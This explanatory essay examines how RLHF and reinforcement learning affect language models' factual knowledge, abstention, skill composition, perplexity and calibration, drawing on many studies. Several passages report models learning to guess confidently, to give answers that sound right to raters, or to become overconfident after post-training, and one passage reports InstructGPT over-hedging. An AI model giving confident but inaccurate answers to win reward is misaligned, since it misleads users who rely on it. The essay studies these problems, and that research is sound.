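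Checking can help a lot, because a rater who looks up a date passes on a fact they didn't already know. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked. However, to save money, it had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so usually nobody else was there to catch a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

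The rankings also carry little information, even less than one bit per comparison, because the comparisons within a ranking overlap. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, comparing $A$ with $C$ adds no information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries about 18.5 bits, although it contains 36 comparisons. Even if every one of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had come with nine answers, all the rankings together would have carried less than 100 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel.

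A few bits of feedback can still identify a correct answer if the model supplies the candidates. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes only ten bits. A rater doesn't have to explain why the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon, because one of the model's answers already contains the explanation.

The reward model also draws on its own pretraining, as well as on raters' judgments. InstructGPT's reward model began as a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, so it could use what it had learned from text to score claims that no rater had judged. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters and had presumably learned many facts that the reward model hadn't.

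The formula for the optimum treats every prompt separately, so it doesn't explain how feedback on one question could improve the answer to another. Any such improvement depends on how the networks generalise. Suppose a rater corrects GPT-4's mistake about balancing a cube on a sphere. The correction might improve the way the model represents balance, or it might only make the model more likely to use one phrase instead of another. The reward model scores only the answer, so both changes would earn the same reward. RLHF therefore doesn't guarantee a better representation, and neither does next-token prediction.

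### Rewarding "I don't know"

One kind of feedback might overcome the limits of raters' knowledge. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, argued in a 2023 talk that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its own uncertainty. The technology news site The Decoder reported the talk, and *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) restates the argument at greater length.

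The argument starts from a problem with supervised fine-tuning. The people who write the example answers don't know what the model knows. Suppose an example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer, *Solo*. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from what it knows, but otherwise it teaches the model to give a confident answer whether or not it knows one. If the example instead says "I don't know" and the model does know, it learns to withhold information.

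Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model writes its own answer and the rater only has to grade it. Let $R_r$, $R_a$ and $R_w$ be the rewards for a right answer, for abstaining and for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns more on average than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_r - R_w}.$$

With the rewards from the worked example (1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer), guessing has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. Goldberg suggests a strong penalty for wrong answers, and changing the rewards to 1, 0 and −3 raises that threshold to 75%. To maximize its reward, the model has to distinguish the questions it can probably answer from those it can't. Schulman thinks that models can already do this, at least for simple questions. If so, training only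 has to connect an existing signal of uncertainty to the words "I don't know". The model learns nothing new about Han Solo, but it uses what it knows more reliably.

In the worked example, however, the probability of "I don't know" fell slightly even with the informed rater. The formula assumes that the model can learn the best answer to each question separately, and a right answer always earns more than abstaining. A real network can't learn each answer separately. It has to apply roughly the same policy to all the questions on which it is equally unsure, including ones it has never seen. Abstaining becomes worthwhile because some of its guesses will be wrong.

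Some of Goldberg's readers objected to the first step of the argument. Fine-tuning can update all of a model's weights, they said, so the Han Solo example might just teach it the name of the film. Goldberg had allowed for this, arguing that memorising one film does no harm, but that developers want the model to generalise, and such examples teach it a general habit of giving an answer. This seems plausible, but it is a claim about what networks learn and needs to be tested by experiment.

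Human feedback also has practical difficulties. Goldberg notes that a model may never answer "I don't know" to begin with, which leaves nothing to reward, and that it may overuse the phrase after learning it. Schulman said that RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also worried about long answers, which usually mix true and false statements, and about rankings, which don't show how much better one answer is than another.

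### What happened with InstructGPT

InstructGPT gave early evidence of how much ordinary human feedback improves truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but their results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to confidently state a falsehood.

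On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. One of Goldberg's readers cited the same results against Schulman's argument, because the models with only supervised fine-tuning made up even less than those with RLHF. Another replied that this difference was small and appeared only in the largest models.

These figures are weak evidence for either side. They count the model's statements that are missing from a document it was given, so they measure how closely it sticks to a text and capture little of its knowledge of the world. OpenAI also hadn't trained InstructGPT the way Schulman recommended. During training, the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness, and they reversed the order only for the final evaluation.

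The raters were told to reward epistemic humility, however, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction made InstructGPT hedge too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, then discussed the density of the cannonball. GPT-3 had answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. *TIAR* (2026) claims that RLHF makes answers sound confident while reducing their accuracy, but InstructGPT's hedging suggests that the effect depends on what raters are told to prefer. InstructGPT also still accepted false premises too readily, for example by offering several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating.

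### Rewards for factuality

More recent work makes factual accuracy an explicit part of the reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most training and evaluation still encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the threshold in the formula above is zero, and even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

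Experiments with this kind of reward have largely matched the formula's predictions. In a pilot study for *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, so the model gave many false answers. *TruthRL* (2025) compared abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, the thresholds for guessing are 25%, 50% and 75%. The negative reward produced more hallucination, the positive one made the model abstain too often, and zero worked best. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found, across several models and datasets, that changing the abstention reward trades accuracy against hallucination.

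A fixed reward for abstaining can teach a model to give up on hard questions that it could have learned to answer with more practice. Many current algorithms sample a group of answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model can't yet answer the question, the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* points out that the algorithm then reinforces abstaining, as long as it scores even slightly higher than a wrong answer. *KARL* therefore first trains the model to find out what it can answer, and only then trains it to abstain.

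*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information before they answer. It first estimates the probability $p$ that the model gets each training question right, and adjusts it with a "courage" factor to get $p^*$. Refusing then earns a base reward of $1 - p^*$, which is higher on questions the model usually gets wrong. This method measures how much the model knows, which Schulman's human raters could not know.

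Long answers need a different reward, because a biography can contain thirty claims of which four are false. The reward can measure precision, the share of claims that are true, but it also has to favour saying enough, because a biography consisting of one true sentence has perfect precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combined a factuality reward with a language model's judgement of the answer's overall quality. Across six benchmarks, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more factual statements.

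*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the reward to the reasoning as well as to the final answer. A language model checks whether a body of evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. This makes the reward less limited by what raters know, since the checker can use documents that no rater has read, but those documents are still text. Most of these methods replace the human who compared two answers with a reference answer or an automatic checker, which makes them more like outcome rewards.

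A model can become much more precise without learning new facts if it stops mixing the facts it already knew with inventions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to do this. It rewards the model for covering the relevant facts and for making true claims, but it ties the reward to facts that the base model could already express and that passed a check. The model doesn't look anything up during training. The goal is for the trained model to state everything the base model knew and nothing more, which makes sense if rewarding other facts would mostly reward lucky guesses.

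## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out ones already there?

Some researchers think that a model gets its knowledge and skills from pretraining, and that nearly all post-training only helps it use them better (elicitation). If they are right, RLHF can make a model's picture of the world more useful but can't add much to it.

### Small changes with large effects

*LIMA* (2023) gave this view its best-known form, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (the training that turns it into an assistant) mostly teaches it which style and format to use. A small set of examples should therefore be enough for alignment. The researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, and fine-tuned a model on them without reinforcement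 learning.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites LIMA as evidence that 1,000 examples are enough to align a model with users' preferences. It also draws a much stronger conclusion, that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. Taken literally, this is true by definition, because eliciting an ability means bringing out one that is already there. The debatable claim is that post-training can only bring out existing abilities.

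*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that post-training changes more than style. It compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems or 1,000 multi-step questions. The specialised models did far better on their own tasks. But this result is compatible with fine-tuning bringing out abilities the models already had. A thousand school maths problems seem too few to teach a model arithmetic, though they may be enough to show it how to set out a calculation.

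Prompting can have a similar effect. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base models with their aligned versions token by token and finds that at most positions both rank the same token first. Its method, URIAL, gives a base model the same prompt, with a few example answers, before every question. This considerably narrowed the gap between the base models and their aligned versions without changing the weights.

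The token comparison is less informative than it sounds, because a single token may carry the fact. Two models' forty-token answers about the Great Wall could match on 39 tokens and still be opposites if one says "yes" where the other says "no". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answers could bring its reasoning performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can't contain the solution to a hard problem, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed to solve it.

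Yildirim and Paul use similar evidence to argue that fine-tuning can't account for everything GPT-4 seems to know about the world. They assume that fine-tuning leaves much of a model frozen. This is true of some methods, such as low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices. It isn't true of RLHF in general, because the RLHF objective doesn't restrict which weights may change.

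Counting the changed weights wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning had added an ability. Fixing the value of a single neuron made Radford's network write negative reviews without adding any knowledge of the products. A developer could also adjust every weight in a model and change only its tone.

Yildirim and Paul's other premise, that a prompted base model can sometimes match a fine-tuned one, is better evidence. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so they must already have contained whatever the model needed to perform that well, apart from anything the prompt supplied. But Yildirim and Paul claim this only for certain cases, and it supports only the conclusion that fine-tuning isn't the source of *all* a model's knowledge of the world. RLHF could still add something where no prompt lets the base model match the fine-tuned one. To find out, researchers need to know what a base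 model can do at its best.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of about 72%. If training raises its pass@1 to 90%, that is a large improvement, but the earlier pass@128 shows that the model could already sometimes find the solution.

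Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual puzzles. The rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so the findings concern outcome rewards, not RLHF. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts at each.

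This can happen if training makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained version solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The trained version's average pass@1 is 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. But given 128 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained version will solve only the first. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

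Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' success, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The results were similar for code, where passing a whole set of tests by luck is even harder.

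They also claim that *all* the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models, but their evidence for this is thinner. Part of it is a perplexity test, in which a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version. They ran this test on two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions that a stronger model wrote, did raise the whole curve. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters did consistently better than its base at both small and large $k$. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning with the ordinary next-token loss, so in this comparison new text expanded what the model could do, while changing the objective through reinforcement learning did not. This is some evidence against the view that the objective is the main thing holding text-trained models back.

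*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a model during training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. It concludes that short reinforcement learning mainly teaches formatting and other scaffolding that brings out existing ability. It also examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model solved after training but got wrong before it, when always choosing its most likely token. With 64 random attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, and about 23.5% of its individual attempts were right.

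But when the experimenters restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Lenient grading presumably doesn't penalize bad formatting, so better formatting can't explain the increase.

Researchers at NVIDIA tried much longer training in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They used about 16,000 GPU hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems whose answers could be checked automatically. A KL penalty normally keeps a model close to its starting point, but they periodically reset that point to a recent version of the model so that the model could keep moving away from the original. Average scores rose by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

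These gains show that long training can keep improving performance, but not whether the abilities were new, because NVIDIA reported average scores and no pass@k curve for the starting model. Some of the improvement on logic puzzles also came from formatting, since the starting model had ignored an instruction to put its answers between certain tags. In several harder categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

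### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning does teach new skills when the training problems require them. They object that the pass@k argument works only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k. The model may have little left to learn on such tasks.

They therefore invented functions that transform strings of characters, and taught a model each function by next-token training. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function after another, such as $g(f(x))$. This is world modelling on a small scale, since the string is a state, each function is an action, and the model has to predict the result of a series of actions.

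After this training, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in the reinforcement learning. The skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either.

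In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. They scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

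Rewarding combinations helps with more ordinary maths as well. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second uses the answer to the first. Compared with reinforcement learning on separate problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and to write expressions with new structures.

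A result in *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The paper uses problems that chain together several calculations in an unusual number system. When supervised fine-tuning included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When fine-tuning included only single calculations, reinforcement learning on the same longer chains produced no improvement, even though the model had all the individual skills.

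### When there is nothing to reward

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests an explanation for the conflict. Knowing the individual skills isn't enough, because the model also has to produce a complete solution by chance now and then. The arithmetic of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm of the kind that compares each sampled answer with its group's average, shows why. Answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

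$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is right, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the right answer's advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and no answer is reinforced.

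Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Three small models learned to do each operation separately with almost perfect accuracy. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences, and trained every copy with GRPO on sequences of two to four operations. The table shows the share of single attempts that were correct before and after GRPO.

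| Mixed examples seen before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Without mixed examples, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems before GRPO, even with 64 attempts at each problem. Two of them learned nothing from GRPO, but Gemma improved. Qu checked Gemma's training logs and found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 20,000, and reinforcement learning raised that to nearly one in two.

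Whether Gemma gained a new ability depends on how many attempts we allow before we call an ability absent. With enough attempts, even random typing will produce a correct proof, so almost any ability counts as already there under pass@k. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts can't keep track of the string in any useful sense, so it seems reasonable to say Gemma acquired the ability in training. GRPO also raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48% after 100 mixed examples, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found at large $k$.

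Testing the component skills separately can also mislead. Some copies had learned the adding operation only inside mixed sequences and almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Yet after training with 300 mixed examples and GRPO, they solved whole sequences in 17% to 40% of single attempts.

Qu controlled a short stage of supervised training, but the models had already been pretrained on a great deal of text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pretraining as well. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each needed two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as right only if every step was right.

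On problems within that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were at the edge of the base model's ability, and it solved some of them within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@128 on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest improvement was 42%. These results suggest that the two sides of the debate have each been right about different problems.

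A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether reinforcement learning can supply something that pretraining left out. The same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers varied how often simple problems in one setting appeared in pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning with half the problems in that setting. When that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model still failed to transfer its skills there after reinforcement learning. When it made up 1%, the model did well even on problems with 20 operations.

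### Does a better world model help?

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned earlier, a model that starts with a better world model should gain more from reinforcement learning. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained small transformers to read the colours of a scrambled cube and write the shortest list of moves that solves it. The input didn't show how the cube looked after each move, so the models had to keep track of that internally.

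Some models were first trained, in a separate stage, to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence. Linear probes could then read the state of the cube from their activations more accurately. These models also relied more on their internal representation of that state. When the experimenters overwrote it with the representation of a different state, the models more often chose a move that suited the new one. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on solutions and trained them with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise.

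On the larger cube, GRPO raised accuracy from 14.7% to 16.9% without the extra stage and from 23.5% to 27.9% with it. The gain was about twice as large with the better world model. Using the same additional data for more supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy less, to 15.0% and 24.2%.

For each cube size, Gupta and colleagues then trained 41 models that differed only in how much of this world-model pretraining they received. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO was 0.80 on the small cube but only 0.35 on the large one. Leaving out the models with the lowest probe accuracy raises the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. The researchers justify this by noting that on the small cube, those models almost never found a solution that GRPO could reward, and on the large cube, they had an unusual amount of room to improve.

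Even so, the effect on the large cube is modest. Among the remaining models, the average gain grew from 4.7 percentage points in the group with the weakest world models to 6.0 in the group with the best. The effect is much larger on the small cube. Accuracy was practically zero before and after GRPO without world-model pretraining, but with the most pretraining, GRPO raised it from 12.9% to 37.7%.

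But more world-model training isn't always better. When the researchers split a fixed amount of data between world-model training and fine-tuning, accuracy usually peaked when about an eighth went to world-model training, because a larger share left too little data for learning to solve cubes.

The experiment shows that a world model can help reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning improves one. The models also learned from labels that gave the colour of every square, and ordinary text has no such labels for the state of the world. Still, if the result carries over to language models, a poor world model would limit what any later training with rewards could achieve.

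### From checkable tasks to human feedback

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from tasks that a program can check, such as string functions, cubes and arithmetic problems. Anyone who knows the rules of these tasks has all the information needed to solve them. A model that learns to apply two functions in a row has gained an ability, and possibly a better world model of the strings, but it hasn't learned any facts about the world outside the problem.

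The evidence on RLHF itself is much more limited. *LIMA* used only supervised examples. The token comparisons in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* are more relevant, since developers often use RLHF to align a model. We can also infer from how RLHF works that it has the same difficulty with solutions the model never produces, because it too scores the model's own answers.

A reward model may ease this difficulty a little, because it can score a nearly right answer above a hopeless one, whereas a checker that accepts only complete solutions gives both zero. But a rater who doesn't work through all twenty moves of a solution may prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident to a right one that sounds hesitant, and the reward model will learn the same preference. RLHF therefore seems less likely than training with a reliable checker to teach a model to track a changing situation over many steps,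 although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

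## Does RLHF also make models worse at modelling the world?

Pretraining trains a model to assign accurate probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, while RLHF trains it to give answers that people like. RLHF could therefore damage what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have found several kinds of damage after RLHF, though much of it seems to affect how the model expresses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

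### Predicting documents

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li and colleagues compared base models with versions tuned to act as assistants by measuring their perplexity on nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two were papers and BBC news stories published after the models' release, and four contained instructions or conversations with chatbots. The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the conversations.

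Li and colleagues call all their tuned models RLHF models, but that label clearly fits only Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta first used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and then trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. Meta then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. *OLMo* (2024) instead describes supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the remaining model, Tulu 2, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with DPO added. Li and colleagues don't specify which one they tested.

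DPO learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log (\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Only differences in reward matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so the constant cancels, and the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

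DPO aims at the same kind of optimum as RLHF, but the model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of writing new ones during training. Perplexity rose in the DPO-trained OLMo as well as in Llama 2-Chat, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

The rise in perplexity might still be superficial, because tuning may only have put too much probability on the model's top token without changing the order of the others. To check the order, Li and colleagues counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages whose last word depends on the whole passage.

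| Model | Last words exactly right | Average number of wrong tokens ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The order did get worse, so tuning did more than make the models more confident. But the larger tuned model predicted almost as many last words correctly as its base model did. Chat models have also recently been trained on many conversations, and a bare story passage is not a conversation.

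Li and colleagues then trained all the models further on text of the same kind as each test collection. The tuned models still did worse than the base models. Li and colleagues conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover, and this caution seems right. The base models started ahead, so the same extra training needn't close the gap, and the experiment doesn't show how much more training would have closed it. Llama 2 and the first OLMo are also old models, and we can't infer from these results how large the gap is in their successors.

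### Why an agent might have to be predictable

The tuned models were much more confident about their own writing. Li and colleagues found that when a tuned model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the figure was well below 0.7, whether the text was their own or a person's. The tuned models also repeated phrases across answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and the most common ten-token phrase for each prompt appeared in 60% of its answers on average. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, a tuned model used the same long phrases in the same order in nearly every answer.

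Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases work as a blueprint. An essay that begins by promising two objections has to include them later, which is easier if the writer already knows roughly what is coming. A base model imitates the whole range of documents that could follow, so one odd token can change the course of the text. They also make a more abstract argument. If every action led to the same mixture of outcomes, planning would be pointless, and an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one whose next state depends partly on chance. An agent should therefore make its own behaviour less random, but predicting documents well requires preserving the randomness in other people's behaviour. They think that a model of fixed capacity will always face some trade-off between acting and predicting.

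However, the argument is about uncertainty over one's own actions. A doctor can know exactly which drug they will prescribe and still be unsure whether it will work. Li and colleagues' measurements fit this distinction fairly well, because the tuned models became very certain only about text they had written. On text by people, they spread their probability over slightly *more* tokens than the base models did. This doesn't refute the trade-off, since the tuned models also predicted that text less accurately, but it suggests that a network can generate predictable text without becoming certain about all the text it is given.

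Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict a model's next few tokens from its activations. Probes on the base model predicted the tuned model's text better than probes on the tuned model predicted the base model's text. They take this as a sign that the tuned model writes within a narrower part of the base model's range.

### What a rise in perplexity means

A model can get worse at predicting documents without losing knowledge of the world. Suppose that 60% of documents that discuss whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon get it wrong, 30% get it right and 10% leave the question open. A base model that matches these shares has a perplexity of about 2.5 on this point, the lowest possible. Feedback from a well-informed rater could shift its probabilities to 19% for the wrong answer, 72% for the right one and 9% for leaving the question open, as in the earlier worked example.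 The model would then usually give the right answer, but its perplexity on the same documents would rise to about 3.8.

This happens with every change to a base model that fits its documents perfectly. If $q(y)$ is the share of documents that continue with $y$, the average loss of a model $\pi$ is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log \pi(y) = -\sum_y q(y) \log q(y) + \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The last sum is a KL divergence, so any departure from $q$ raises the loss, whether the model has corrected a popular error or started writing in bullet points. A researcher can't tell from perplexity on web pages which of these has happened. The results on conversations are a little more surprising, but RLHF doesn't train a model to imitate other people's conversations either.

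Results on tests of factual knowledge differ from those on perplexity. *OLMo* reports scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. The base model got 28.3% right, barely better than chance. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 47.3%, and DPO then lowered it slightly to 46.2%. The model probably didn't learn all those extra answers in fine-tuning, and may only have learned how to handle the question format, but it certainly hadn't lost the facts. On TruthfulQA, the share of true and informative answers rose from 31.6% to 41.2% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 52.0% with DPO.

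Ivison and colleagues tested Tulu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO, which separates its effect from that of supervised fine-tuning. DPO changed MMLU scores by half a point at most, but the largest model's score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark, fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Preference training can therefore do serious damage that doesn't show up in MMLU scores.

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, report mixed results from full RLHF with PPO on Zhipu AI's Chinese chatbot. GPT-4 graded the answers to professional knowledge questions out of ten. Compared with their supervised versions, the 6-billion-parameter model improved from 4.80 to 5.93, while the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 7.47 to 7.27. Both models got better at writing, but only the larger one got better at logic problems. The better reward model agreed with human preferences in only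 about 65% of test comparisons, so it is perhaps surprising that knowledge didn't suffer more.

### Keeping some prediction in the training

Developers can limit the damage by continuing some next-token training during RLHF. The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_x[\log \pi(x)],$$

where $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, $x$ is a piece of existing text and $\gamma$ sets how much predicting it counts. For InstructGPT, $x$ came from the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the losses RLHF had caused on standard language tests, without making raters like the answers less. This is some evidence against a steep trade-off between acting and predicting, although the tests measured skills such as reading comprehension and translation rather than perplexity.

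Hou and colleagues had a narrower problem. After RLHF, their model no longer gave its name as ChatGLM when asked who it was, and it sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. They added a next-token loss on a small set of human-annotated prompts and answers for particular tasks. This can preserve the habits those examples cover, but it doesn't train the model to stay good at predicting documents in general. They recommend the method from experience, but their ablation experiments tested only other parts of the training.

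### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Calibration is a better test of a model's picture of the world than perplexity, because it compares the model's probabilities with the facts. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, for example, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less so after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as a general pattern, and adds that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

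Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why training a model to predict text would make it calibrated. Suppose that when a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers whenever its top answer gets 70%. If this adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during pretraining. A well-trained base model should therefore be calibrated, at least when it can predict, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer.

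Rewards change the model's incentive, because they can favour always giving the best guess over giving each answer as often as it is right. Suppose the model can't tell a set of questions apart, and its best guess is right on 60% of them and its second guess on 40%. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, dividing its answers 60 to 40 earns 0.52 on average, while always giving the best guess earns 0.6. The KL penalty limits this shift, but often not by much. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, an advantage of 0.2 in average reward multiplies the odds on the best guess by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At the optimum, the model would put nearly all its probability on answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

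To test their theory, Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in an answer's meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from several families, using trivia, factual questions and maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. The post-trained models were often overconfident.

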